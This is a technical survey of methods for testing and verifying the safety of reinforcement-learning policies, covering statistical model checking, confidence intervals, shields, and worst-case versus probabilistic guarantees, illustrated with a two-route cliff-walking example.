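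Finding faults requires deciding which states are safe, which can be slow. Schmalz and Jain show that the most effective earlier algorithm, a depth-first search, takes exponential time on some models. They construct one with 2d + 2 states in which the search has to follow 2^d paths. Working backwards from the failure states takes only linear time, but in practice there are too many unsafe states to go through. Their algorithm starts from a given policy and changes it only where it finds an unsafe state. It was about as fast as the depth-first search on the earlier benchmarks and scaled exponentially better on a version of Flappy Bird.

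*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the work on importance-driven testing, describes a scheme that keeps the probabilities. The risk of an action is the lowest failure probability still achievable after it, the same quantity that the ranking uses. A state is safe if every action's risk is within the limit, critical if only some are, dangerous if none is, and unsafe if the failure has already happened. With a limit of 0.02, A is safe and B is critical. With a limit of 0.005, A becomes critical and B dangerous.

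Rieder and colleagues use these categories to explain a shield, a program that blocks an agent's risky actions as the agent runs. The categories describe the model, not a particular policy, so they can't replace testing the policy. For example, with a risk limit of 0.02, *linger* counts as safe because its risk is 0.01, but a policy that always lingers is certain to fall.

### Undecided states and borrowed verdicts

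The algorithm stops once the gap between the bounds is below ε at every state, even if the limit lies between the bounds at some of them. Suppose the limit in the two-route example were 0.005, with ε set to 0.05 as in the experiments. After the query on the ledge, the bounds from A are 0 and 1/99. The gap is below ε everywhere, so the algorithm stops. But 0.005 lies between the bounds, so A stays undecided, although one more query would have shown that the policy fails there. A smaller ε, or a rule that continues until every state has a verdict, would avoid this. States can also be left undecided when a query budget runs out. The policy has not been proved safe from an undecided state, so that state does not count as a pass.

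The version for very large models provides no safety guarantee. Pranger and colleagues used it on a policy for the Atari game Skiing, in which the player must avoid trees and poles. The model has about 2.2 million states, described by the skier's position, tilt and speed. The algorithm groups the highest-ranked states into clusters of similar ones and tests a random 20% of each cluster. It marks the whole cluster as failing if any test fails, and as safe otherwise.

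In this version, a test is a run of the policy from the chosen state rather than a query. The algorithm then turns the cluster's states into end points, and a run that reaches one counts as a failure or a success according to the cluster's verdict.

Failing a whole cluster because of one bad state at worst marks some good states as unsafe, but passing a whole cluster on a sample can hide a failure. In a cluster of 25, the algorithm tests five states. If exactly one state is bad, the sample misses it 80% of the time, and if five are bad, it misses all of them 29% of the time. A missed failure also affects the states that lead into the cluster, because runs that enter it then count as safe.

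Pranger and colleagues acknowledge that this version can miss unsafe behaviour. It assumes that the policy acts similarly in similar states, which is plausible for a smooth controller but isn't part of the model. But it is faster. Clusters averaging 25 states cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five and the evaluation time from 127 minutes to about 86, not counting the time to draw the game's images. Larger clusters needed more tests than clusters of 25, because they led the method to reject more good states and left more states to check around the edges.

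In principle, a tester could extend an answer to a whole cluster without guessing. Marzari and colleagues survey tools for single decisions that can prove a claim about a network's output for every input in a region. If such a tool proved that the network takes the same action throughout a cluster, one query would reveal the action for every state in it, and the bounds would remain valid. The obstacle is that the worst-case time for such proofs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

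### When a query has no fixed answer

The soundness argument assumes that a policy always chooses the same action in a given state. If a policy chooses at random, a single query can lead the tester to rule out an action that the policy sometimes takes, so the policies the tester still allows no longer include the real one. For example, the policy that goes from A to the ledge and rushes there 11% of the time will probably return *step* when queried once on the ledge. The tester will then report a failure probability of at most 1/99, although the true probability is 2.01%.

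Pranger and colleagues' algorithm covers only deterministic policies, and they leave random ones to future work. If the tester can read the policy's probabilities, the weighted average from the previous section can replace the single action in each queried state, and the argument still holds.

Memory causes the same problem. A policy might step on its first attempt at the ledge and rush on every later one. Querying only the first attempt returns *step* and gives a bound of 1/99, but the policy's failure probability is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.011. The difference is small here only because second attempts are rare. The tester therefore has to include the memory in the state and query first and later attempts separately. This multiplies the number of states, and a policy that can remember an unlimited history doesn't fit into a finite model.

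Language models used as policies raise both difficulties. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) tested several on small tasks, including the frozen lake. Their tool writes each state as a prompt, sends it to the model and reads an action from the reply. The rest works like Gross and Spieker's method. The prompt contains only the current state, and a fixed random seed makes the model give the same reply each time.

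The tool therefore verifies the language model together with the prompt's wording, the seed and the program that reads the replies. If a reply contains no valid action, that program may substitute a default one, which then counts as the policy's decision. The proof doesn't cover an agent that keeps its earlier conversation in context or samples its replies afresh, because that agent is a different policy.

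## What sampled runs can and cannot show

Statistical model checking doesn't require a program to build the model's states and solve equations over them, as exact results and bounds from a few queries both do. The tester fixes the policy, simulates k independent runs from the start and counts the number f that fail. The estimated failure probability is f/k, which the tester reports with a confidence interval, often at the 95% level.

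Each run needs a clear outcome. In the two-route example, every simulated run eventually ends in G or F, but in other models a run can loop forever without reaching either. Budde and colleagues note that detecting this in general requires storing the visited states, so sampling loses the attraction of needing only a small, constant amount of memory. A tester can cap the length of runs instead, but the result then covers only failure within that many steps.

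Some intervals will miss the true probability because a random sample can be unrepresentative, and the confidence level limits how often this happens. A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true probability over repeated use. The method is sound at 95% if its coverage is at least 95%, whatever the true probability is.

### Two sound intervals

The Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of runs in advance. For an interval of f/k plus or minus ε with an error rate of at most δ, the tester needs

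k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 18,445 runs. The number is the same for every policy and every model, however many states the model has.

The Clopper-Pearson interval makes better use of the same data. Its upper end is the failure probability at which f or fewer failures would have a chance of δ/2. Its lower end is the failure probability at which f or more failures would have that same chance, or 0 if there were no failures. Even in the worst case, when the estimate is near one half, 9,701 runs are enough to put both ends within 0.01 of the estimate.

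The difference is larger when failures are rare. The two-route policy, whose true failure probability is 1/99, falls about 186 times in 18,445 runs. With exactly 186 falls, the Okamoto interval runs from 0.01% to 2.01%, which is slightly too high to show that the policy meets the 2% requirement. The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.87% to 1.16%.

### Why the textbook interval fails

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, based on the normal approximation. With p̂ for the estimate f/k, the 95% interval is

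p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k)

Here is what a tester of the two-route policy could see in a batch of 100 runs, with negative lower ends set to 0:

| Falls in 100 runs | Chance of this | Textbook interval | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.6% |
| 1 | 37% | 0 to 3.0% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 2 | 19% | 0 to 4.7% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 3 | 6% | 0 to 6.3% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.2% to 7.8% | 1.1% to 9.9% |

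When no run in a batch falls, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved that the policy never falls. More than a third of batches have no falls, so the textbook interval contains 1/99 only about 64% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains it about 98% of the time. Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson method "exact", but Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, consider the name slightly misleading because the interval's coverage is often higher than the stated level.

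More runs would help the textbook interval here, but for any fixed number of runs, some failure probabilities are so small that the interval will usually contain only 0. Other popular formulas, such as the Wilson score interval, reach 95% coverage only on average over all possible probabilities. Their coverage can be poor when the probability is near 0, as it is for a policy that rarely fails.

### Clean runs and rare failures

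How many runs without a fall would it take to claim a failure probability below 1%? If the probability were 1% or more, n clean runs in a row would have a chance of at most 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 clean runs support the claim at 95% confidence. (The claim has only an upper limit, so the whole 5% goes on one side. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval would need 368.)

For the two-route policy, the claim would be false, because the policy's failure probability is 1/99, slightly more than 1%. A tester would still see 299 clean runs, and so make the false claim, about 4.8% of the time, which is within the error rate that the confidence level allows.

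The actual requirement, a fall rate of at most 2%, needs only 149 runs without a fall, but the policy has just a 22% chance of achieving that. A tester who expects some falls should plan a larger sample. For example, ten falls in 1,000 runs give a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, which is entirely below 2%.

As a rule of thumb, claiming a failure probability below p takes about 3/p clean runs. The operator who wanted at most a 2% chance of any fall in 1,000 trips needs a risk per trip of about one in 50,000, and so about 150,000 clean runs. A limit of one in a billion would take about three billion. Plain sampling quickly becomes impractical as the limit gets smaller, though simulation methods for rare events can reduce the number of runs needed.

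### Looking at the data more than once

A tester who queries a known model can stop as soon as the result is favourable, but doing this with sampled runs invalidates the guarantee. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs and sees one fall. The tester then finds in a table of sample sizes that one fall in 473 runs would also support "below 1%" at 95% confidence, so they add 174 runs and hope for no more falls. Either plan alone would have been sound, but using both gives the tester two chances to make the claim, and they make it falsely about the two-route policy 7.3% of the time.

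*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a tester recalculates a standard confidence interval after every run and never stops, then for some failure probabilities and high enough confidence levels, the interval is certain to exclude the true value at some point. The estimate converges to the true value, but the interval narrows slightly too fast to contain all of the estimate's fluctuations.

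The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. A tester can also divide the permitted chance of error among the looks at the data, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, which keeps the total below 5%. Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which give an interval after every sample and limit the chance that any of them is ever wrong, so the tester may stop at any time.

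One study found that most earlier methods for decision processes with unknown probabilities reused the full error allowance each time they checked the data, which invalidates their correctness proofs. In practice, the study found no implementation that failed reliably, because the Hoeffding-type bound in these tools is so cautious. Confidence sequences fixed the proofs and needed, on average, about 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

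### A review of the tools

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers, plus their own new version of one of them, modes. Eight of the eleven could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, and all of those except PRISM, FIG and SBIP used a sound method. Ten tools could set the number of runs automatically to reach a requested precision, but only two, Plasma Lab and SBIP, used a provably sound method, the Okamoto bound.

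Most of the other tools checked after each run whether the interval was narrow enough to stop. UPPAAL SMC did this with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are sound for a fixed number of runs but not under this stopping rule. Two tools used a method by Chen that appears sound in calculations but lacks a full proof.

For probabilities, coverage can be calculated instead of estimated. The number of failures in k runs follows a binomial distribution, so coverage is the total probability of the failure counts whose intervals contain the true value, as in the table above. Budde and colleagues calculated it across the whole range of probabilities. They recommend Clopper-Pearson, with the number of runs calculated in advance from the worst case if the user specifies a precision. They advise against the Okamoto bound because it needs too many runs.

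### Why expected rewards are harder

A run either fails or doesn't, so its result is 0 or 1, but a reward, such as the number of steps or the fuel used, may have no upper limit. In the two-route example, a walker can stay on the ledge for any number of steps. Very rare runs with very large rewards can determine the average without appearing in the sample.

Budde and colleagues tested the normal interval on a small chain in which a rare outcome carries a high reward. With 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. To see whether this also happens in realistic models, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times on each of 44 benchmark problems, using 1,000 runs each time, and counted how often the interval contained a reference value. The normal interval did so significantly less than 95% of the time on 10 of the 44 problems, but never less than 90.8%.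 With a rule that stopped sampling once the interval was narrow enough, the rate fell short of 95% on 16 problems and was as low as 72.3% on one.

Sound methods exist when the reward has a known maximum. A step limit gives such a maximum, since no run can collect more than the largest reward per step times the number of steps. Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality here, which bounds the whole distribution of rewards at once. Without a step limit, they prove that a two-sided interval is possible in principle, but the runs it requires are impractically long even for five states. Their practical method gives only a lower bound. It sets a small share of the observed rewards, the largest ones, to 0 and averages over all runs, including those.

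The lower bound is little help with cost or delay, where the worry is that the average may be too high. But the same runs can still give upper limits on other measures, such as quantiles. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) analysed a model with 17 billion states in which someone draws coupons until the collection is complete. From 1,000 runs, they found that the expected number of draws was at least 11.8, but could give no upper bound. They could place the 30% quantile, the number of draws within which at least 30% of runs finish, at 10 or 11.

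### Two meanings of "probabilistic guarantee"

In the model, the two-route policy falls with probability exactly 1/99. That result is certain, while a result from sampled runs is uncertain and comes with a stated confidence. People call both probabilistic guarantees, but the first describes chance in the process, and the confidence in the second reflects the tester's limited knowledge. More runs reduce the tester's uncertainty without changing the probability of a fall.

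A single result can contain both a probability and a confidence level. In "with 95% confidence, the policy falls on at most 2% of trips", the 2% describes trips, and the 95% describes how reliable the testing procedure is. By the Okamoto bound, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% at plus or minus 0.01 takes about twice as many runs (38,005), while halving the width of the interval takes four times as many.

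A tester can also have statistical confidence in a claim that involves no probability. Suppose the tester doesn't know where the action *long* can lead, but knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If 299 tries of *long* produce no fall, the tester can say with 95% confidence that *long* never leads directly to a fall.

### When the model is known but too large

Two equations give the exact answer for the two-route example, so it doesn't need sampling. Sampling is the right choice when the model is known but has too many states to list, because the simulator needs only the current state and the rules for the next one.

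Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, applied statistical model checking to neural networks that drive a car on a grid. The car's state is its position and velocity, and each attempt to accelerate or brake fails with probability 0.2. At every step of a simulated run, a model checker called modes passes the state to the network and carries out the action it returns. They required an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence and capped each run at 10,000 steps.

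Enlarging one track until the model had almost 150 million states hardly increased the number of runs needed per starting square, and the time per square rose only in proportion to the size of the map. The policy's quality had a larger effect on the number of runs. Policies that almost always crashed or almost always succeeded needed few, while those in between needed the most because their results varied more.

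The analysis also revealed faults that the training statistics did not show. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one network's average return rose slightly, but its probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start of the track dropped below 25%.

Finding this took separate batches of runs from each square, because runs from one start may give no information about another. Suppose a two-route policy takes *long* in A and *rush* in B. A million runs from A would all end without a fall, since none visits the ledge, yet the policy falls 10% of the time from B. The exact calculation gives values for all the states it covers at once, whereas sampling needs new runs for each start. This is partly why the scaling study by Gros and colleagues took 158,377 processing hours.

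Testing more starts also creates more chances for error. A map of 30 by 33 squares has up to 990 starts, and if each start's interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 may be wrong. To be 95% confident that all the intervals are right, the tester can divide the 5% by 990 and use the result as the allowed chance of error for each interval. With the Okamoto bound, this less than triples the number of runs per start, from 18,445 to about 53,000.

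### When the transition probabilities are unknown

Counting failures doesn't require knowing the model. If the tester can run the policy on the real system, independently and under the same conditions each time, the intervals are valid for that system even if the transition probabilities are unknown. But whole runs can take a lot of time or money, and some testers can only observe single transitions.

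*Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this second situation, in which the policy and rewards are known but the transition probabilities aren't. The tester repeatedly picks any state and action and observes one next state, dividing the samples among the state-action pairs in fixed proportions. The policy's value is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The tester must decide whether this value is above or below a threshold, with an error rate of at most δ.

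The number of samples depends on the nearest model that would give the opposite answer. Let P be the true model, Q any model with the opposite answer, and ω(s, a) the share of samples spent on action a in state s. For small δ, the expected number of samples is at least about

ln(1/δ) / min over Q of Σ ω(s, a) · KL(P(s, a), Q(s, a))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly samples reveal that they come from one distribution and not another.

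The same reasoning works for failure probabilities. Suppose the two-route policy has a limit of 0.02. If the tester already knows that *short* has only one possible outcome, only *step* needs sampling. The nearest model with the opposite answer is one in which the policy falls with probability 0.02, and distinguishing it from the true model takes roughly 1,000 samples of *step* at 95% confidence. With a limit of 0.011, just above 1/99, it would take about 80,000.

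Finding the nearest opposing model is hard because a policy can pass in two models but fail in a mixture of them. Ariu and colleagues therefore instead search the models still close enough to the data for the one least favourable to the current answer, and stop sampling when even that model leaves the answer unchanged. Their threshold for "close enough" accounts for checking after every sample. They prove that the number of samples matches the lower bound as δ approaches 0. In experiments with two, three and five states, their method needed fewer samples than an adapted version of an earlier method, but these experiments used a simpler solver that the proof doesn't cover.

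A tester often can't put a real system into a state of their choice. Kueffner and colleagues allow sampling only along runs from the initial state, but they assume that the tester knows which transitions are possible, or at least a lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities. If the tester knows neither, no finite sample is enough to determine what eventually happens. For example, when someone tosses a coin until it shows heads, heads is certain to come up eventually if its probability is above zero and impossible if it is zero, but a long series of tails is consistent with both.

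## Probability bounds and worst-case guarantees

The tested two-route policy falls on about one trip in 99, so it meets the requirement that the probability of a fall be at most 0.02 but fails the stricter requirement that it never fall. Both verdicts are exact and follow from the same induced chain.

Probabilistic model checking weights each outcome by its probability, so a fall on the first attempt at the ledge adds 0.01 to the failure probability. Worst-case verification checks whether any allowed outcome violates the property, so a single run that falls fails the check, however unlikely it is. If the outcomes are random, this check needs only the support of each action, which is the set of next states with non-zero probability. The support of *step* is {G, F, B}, and would be the same if the chance of a fall were one half or one in a billion.

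The equations differ in one operation. For the failure probability, each state's value is the weighted average of the values in the possible next states. For the worst case over random outcomes, it is the largest of those values:

w(s) = max w(s′), over next states s′ in the support of P(s, σ(s))

Here w(F) = 1 and w(G) = 0, where a value of 1 means that a fall is possible. For the tested policy, w(B) = max(w(G), w(F), w(B)) = 1, and w(A) = w(B) = 1. For a policy that takes *long*, the equation w(A) = max(w(G), w(A)) has many solutions. The correct one is the smallest, 0, because no path leads from A to F. In practice, a program searches the graph for a path to a failure state instead of solving the equations.

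### Why zero probability means no path

In a finite model, "never reaches F" holds on every path exactly when the failure probability is 0, because any path to F has finitely many steps, each with positive probability.

The same argument limits how small a non-zero failure probability can be. If a path from the start to F visits a state twice, removing the part between the two visits leaves a shorter path to F. Repeating this gives a path that visits no state twice, so in a model with n states it has at most n − 1 steps. If p is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the chain, that path has probability at least pⁿ⁻¹, and so the failure probability is also at least pⁿ⁻¹.

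The two-route example has four states, and the smallest transition probability under the tested policy is 0.01, so the failure probability is either 0 or at least 0.01³, one in a million. A proven upper bound below that would show that no path reaches F. With a million states, this threshold is far too small to be useful, so a graph search is the practical method.

The equivalence can fail in models with continuous quantities. If the wind speed can take any value in a range and a policy leads to a fall only at exactly 12 metres per second, a fall is possible but has probability 0.

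### Surely and almost surely

Probabilistic and worst-case claims about reaching a goal differ even in a finite model. If a walker always takes *long*, the model still contains a path that stays in A forever, although its probability is 0. In the literature on games and decision processes, such a policy reaches G *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1, but not *surely*, meaning on every path. Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, give the example of a sender who repeats a message over an unreliable network until it arrives. They describe the sure version as treating chance as an opponent.

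*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1998) illustrates the difference between sure and almost-sure winning with a snowball fight. In each round, one player throws at the left or right window while the other chooses which window to stand behind. A thrower who picks the window by coin toss will almost surely hit eventually (with probability 1), whatever the other player does, but the hit isn't sure because every throw could miss. The paper adds a weaker category, *limit-sure*, for games in which a player can get the probability of winning as close to 1 as they like without reaching it. In a decision process, which has only one player, limit-sure and almost-sure winning are equivalent.

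The grades also differ in how long success can take. A player who can surely reach the target can do so within a number of rounds no larger than the number of states. If the player can only almost surely reach it, the expected time is bounded, but the actual time is not. The *long* route takes 10/9 steps on average, but no fixed number of steps guarantees success. The probability of success within three steps is 0.999.

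De Alfaro and colleagues prove that all three grades coincide for safety properties, such as always staying out of F. Their theorem extends the equivalence above to games with an opponent.

Almost-sure claims were the usual standard in early work on randomised programs. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) defines an ordinary program as correct if all its computations satisfy the specification, and a randomised program as correct if it satisfies the specification with probability 1. The paper also notes that the exact transition probabilities don't matter for this check. If *long* succeeded only once in 10,000 tries, a walker would still reach G almost surely, after 10,000 steps on average.

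This requires the chance of success to stay fixed, as it does in a finite model. If the chance were 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, half of all walkers would never arrive.

### What the worst case ranges over

A claim about "the worst case" is incomplete unless it specifies what varies. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) use a grid world in which a robot must visit three goals in order. The robot moves in the intended direction 70% of the time and slips left or right 15% of the time each. A language model writes a list of rules, which may allow several moves in the same state. In the running example, one list has a "worst case" probability of 0.793 of reaching the second goal before the third, below the required 0.8, and a new list achieves 0.822.

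The value 0.793 is the lowest probability of meeting the requirement over all ways of choosing among the allowed moves, averaged over the slips. If it meets the threshold, so does every controller that keeps to the allowed moves. A worst case over slips would be either 0 or 1, because either some sequence of slips breaks the requirement or none does.

The table lists six things that a worst case can range over. In the last five rows, p is the bound on the failure probability, and each example gives the smallest p that can be proved.

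| Worst case over | Resulting claim | In the two-route example |
|---|---|---|
| Random outcomes | No run of the policy ever fails | False for the tested policy, true for one that takes *long* |
| Unresolved choices | Whatever an opponent chooses, the failure probability is at most p | p = 10% if an opponent picks every action |
| Start states | From every start in the set, the failure probability is at most p | p = 1/99 for the tested policy, starting in A or B |
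| Unqueried decisions | Whatever the policy does in unqueried states, the failure probability is at most p | p = 10% after querying only A, 1/99 after querying only B |
| Transition probabilities | For all values in the stated ranges, the failure probability is at most p | p = 1.52% if *step* falls with a probability of 0.5% to 1.5% and stays on the ledge with 1% |
| Disturbed observations | For every reading within the stated error, the failure probability is at most p | p = 10% if a wrong reading can make the policy rush |

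A claim can be both probabilistic and worst-case. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis consider programs that behave partly at random and run several processes at the same time, where the model doesn't say which process moves next. Such a program is correct if it meets its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler, meaning every way of choosing the next process.

### Worst case over choices, average over chance

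The maximum and minimum probabilities that model checkers compute are worst and best cases over choices, but not over chance. The equation for the maximum, which also gave the upper bounds for unqueried decisions, contains both operations:

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), summed over next states s′

The maximum covers the choices and the sum averages over chance. In the two-route example, even the worst policy, *short* followed by *rush*, reaches the goal on 90% of trips, but the worst outcome of a single trip is still a fall.

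*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the example of a robot that must have at least an 80% chance of reaching its goal within ten steps, whatever strategy it follows. This requirement covers even the worst strategy but still allows for some failures by chance. An opponent in this kind of model can react to everything that has happened so far but can't foresee the next random outcome.

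Suppose a second hiker stands on the ledge and can either keep still or nudge the walker. If the hiker keeps still, *step* works as before. A nudge raises the chance of a fall from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the chance of reaching G by the same amount. The model gives no probability for a nudge, so the tester takes the maximum probability of a fall over the hiker's choices, which is 0.03/0.99, or about 3.03%. The policy therefore fails the 0.02 requirement. The tester could instead assume that the hiker nudges a quarter of the time, which gives 1.52%, but the model doesn't contain that assumption.

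### Verifying neural policies against an adversary

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) uses a definition of safety that combines worst-case and probabilistic criteria. A policy is unsafe if, for some allowed start state and some adversary, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state exceeds a limit. The adversary decides whatever the model leaves open after the policy has chosen its action. Calling a policy safe therefore means that this probability, which averages over chance outcomes, is within the limit for every allowed start state and every adversary.

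The models are finite but mostly too large to list state by state. The method groups states by whether they satisfy certain conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1, and treats each group as one abstract state. It keeps a transition between groups if the policy can take it from at least one state in the starting group. A constraint solver checks this using the whole neural network. The abstract model includes every behavior of the real one, and perhaps others, so its maximum failure probability is an upper bound on the real one. If that bound is within the limit, the policy is safe.

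If the abstract model's failure probability exceeds the limit, the excess may come from how states were grouped. The method then collects the most likely abstract paths to failure until their total probability exceeds the limit, and checks whether the policy can follow all of them from a single start state. If it can, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the method adds conditions that separate the wrongly grouped states and starts again. The process must end because the number of states is finite. Repeating the procedure with higher and lower limits can also tighten upper and lower bounds on the maximum failure probability.

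Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and neural policy, including stacking blocks that sometimes drop onto the table and driving a truck that may drop packages. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, the method determined the maximum failure probability to within 0.05 in 16 cases. In ten of these it was at least 0.95, and in the other six it was between 0.17 and 0.41. In five of the other 16 cases, the final lower and upper bounds were less than 0.3 apart. For the truck, the tightest bounds were 0.1 and 1.

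The lower bound was at least 0.1 in all 32 cases, so each of these policies has a path to failure from some allowed start. A worst-case check over random outcomes would therefore have rejected all 32, without distinguishing a policy that fails at most 19% of the time from one that fails at least 95% of the time. An earlier version of the method treated random outcomes as choices without probabilities. Adding the probabilities made the abstract models only slightly slower to build but made the search for real counterexamples much harder. In eight cases, the method had to collect more than 10,000 paths.

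General-purpose model checkers did worse. Of five tools tried in various configurations, only Storm solved a case. It solved one, in 180 seconds, while the new method took less than 80. For this comparison the team wrote each network into the checker's input language, instead of querying the network from outside as Gross and Spieker do.

### Checking one decision at a time

Many tools for verifying neural networks address a smaller problem. The user specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the tool tries to prove that none of those inputs leads to an unsafe output. Such a proof covers the worst case over disturbed observations for a single decision. A slide in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) shows an image classifier that mistakes a red traffic light for a green one after a change to one pixel.

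A common technique passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a small network on the ledge reads a wind speed v between 1 and 2, gives *step* a score of 2v and *rush* a score of v + 0.4, and picks the higher score. The score for *step* lies between 2 and 4, and the score for *rush* between 1.4 and 2.4. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove which action the network picks. Splitting the input range at 1.5 gives tighter bounds. In the lower half, *step* scores at least 2 and *rush* at most 1.9. In the upper half, *step* scores at least 3 and *rush* at most 2.4. This proves that the network picks *step* at every wind speed between 1 and 2. Large networks may need a huge number of splits.

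Marzari and colleagues give two conflicting definitions of this problem. A policy violates the property under the first if at least one input in the set leads to an unsafe output, and under the second if the computed range of outputs lies entirely inside the unsafe set. A network that rushes for half of its possible readings therefore violates the property under the first definition but not the second. To prove safety, a tool has to show that the range of outputs doesn't overlap the unsafe set. If they partly overlap, the result is inconclusive, as it was before the split in the example.

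Such checks ignore what happens before and after the decision, so passing one doesn't show how often a policy fails, and failing one can be harmless. For example, a policy that takes *long* in A but would rush on the ledge fails the check for the ledge, but a walker who starts in A never reaches the ledge.

False alarms are more common for policies with memory, because the network's output also depends on an internal state, and many internal states can't result from any real history. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that exact worst-case verification requires too much computation for these policies and is poorly suited to them. Its method learns to approximate the internal states that can occur and estimates the rate of violations by sampling. This avoids many false alarms, but unlike a worst-case check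 that includes too many internal states, it can miss a violation if the approximation leaves out a state that can occur.

### "Formal" and "probabilistic" methods

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues sort verification methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they check one decision or whole runs, and how strong their guarantees are. The distinction between single decisions and whole runs is useful because it shows which tools account for the environment. The distinction between formal and probabilistic methods is less clear, because a method can be probabilistic in its result or in its reasoning. The calculation of 1/99, for example, is a formal proof whose result is a probability.

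The same is possible for single decisions. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe, given a probability distribution over its inputs. They divide the inputs into regions and prove some safe and others unsafe. Suppose the wind speed in the small network above is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The ranges prove that the network steps for speeds from 1 to 2 and rushes for speeds from 0 to 0.1, so the probability that it steps is between 50% and 95%. (The true value is 80%.) Splitting the regions further would narrow these bounds. The bounds are guaranteed, so they have no confidence level attached.

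For whole runs, the survey defines a violation as at least one trajectory breaking the specification. The tested two-route policy therefore violates "never fall", and would even if its failure probability were one in a billion. A requirement that the failure probability be at most 0.02 is a different property, and a tester can prove it as rigorously as any other, although the survey treats estimates of likelihood as a relaxation of its standard.

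The survey also states that worst-case methods either miss rare events over long horizons or overestimate them. A search that covers every path with positive probability can't miss a rare failure that the model contains, but one that stops after a fixed number of steps can miss failures that happen later.

Methods that give up soundness can be much faster. The survey compares tools that map all the inputs for which a policy acts unsafely. For a lunar-landing policy, a sound method covered 75.1% of the unsafe region in 85 seconds, while a sampling method covered 76.5% in 12 seconds with an error of 0.5%. Sampling works well for a developer looking for bugs, but its map can't support a claim that holds for every input.

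### Choosing between the guarantees

A worst-case guarantee over random outcomes is often impossible. From the ledge, both actions can end in a fall, so no policy that starts there can guarantee that the agent never falls. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that a shield enforcing such a guarantee as an agent runs blocks every action that could lead to failure, however small the probability, which may leave the agent with very few actions. In the two-route example, such a shield would block *short* in A even if the chance of falling from the ledge were one in a billion.

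Worst-case safety has a practical advantage over a probability limit, because it can be enforced one decision at a time. If every decision leads only to states from which the agent can still surely avoid failure, the whole run is safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do the equivalent for a probability limit, which would mean guaranteeing the limit without ever interfering with a policy that already meets it.

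For example, a coin toss might send the agent to one of two states, each with one fatal and one harmless action, with the probability of a fatal outcome limited to 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state meets the limit, while a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. When the agent picks the fatal action in the state it reaches, the shield can't distinguish between these policies, because that depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

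Probability bounds allow disasters if they are rare enough, and the average can hide how bad the rare cases are. Kwiatkowska considers it too strict to require that no disturbed input ever changes a decision, but also finds that averaging over all inputs isn't enough. A compromise is to average over only the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For the two-route policy, falls within the worst 5% of trips amount to about 1.01% of all trips, so about 20% of the trips in that group end in a fall.

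Errors in the model also affect the two guarantees differently. If the true chance of a fall on each *step* were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the failure probability would be 0.0202 and the policy would miss its requirement. The claim that a walker on the *long* route never falls would remain true under any change in the probabilities that leaves the same transitions possible. But if *long* had a one-in-a-million chance of a fall that the model omitted, that claim would be false, even though the failure probability would be only about 1.1 in a million, far below 0.02.

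A developer can require both kinds of guarantee from one policy. Doyen and Guha study strategies that satisfy a critical requirement surely and another almost surely. Taking *long* is a simple example, since the walker surely avoids F and almost surely reaches G.

A strategy that must satisfy a critical requirement on every path and a second requirement with probability 1 may need unlimited memory. A strategy that satisfies both with probability 1 can still have paths that break the critical one, even though their total probability is 0. To rule these out, the strategy must at some point switch to behaviour that satisfies the critical requirement on every path, possibly at the expense of the second, but rarely enough that the second still holds with probability 1. If the second requirement needs to hold only with some chosen probability, the problem has also been solved for decision processes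 but remains open for games with an opponent.

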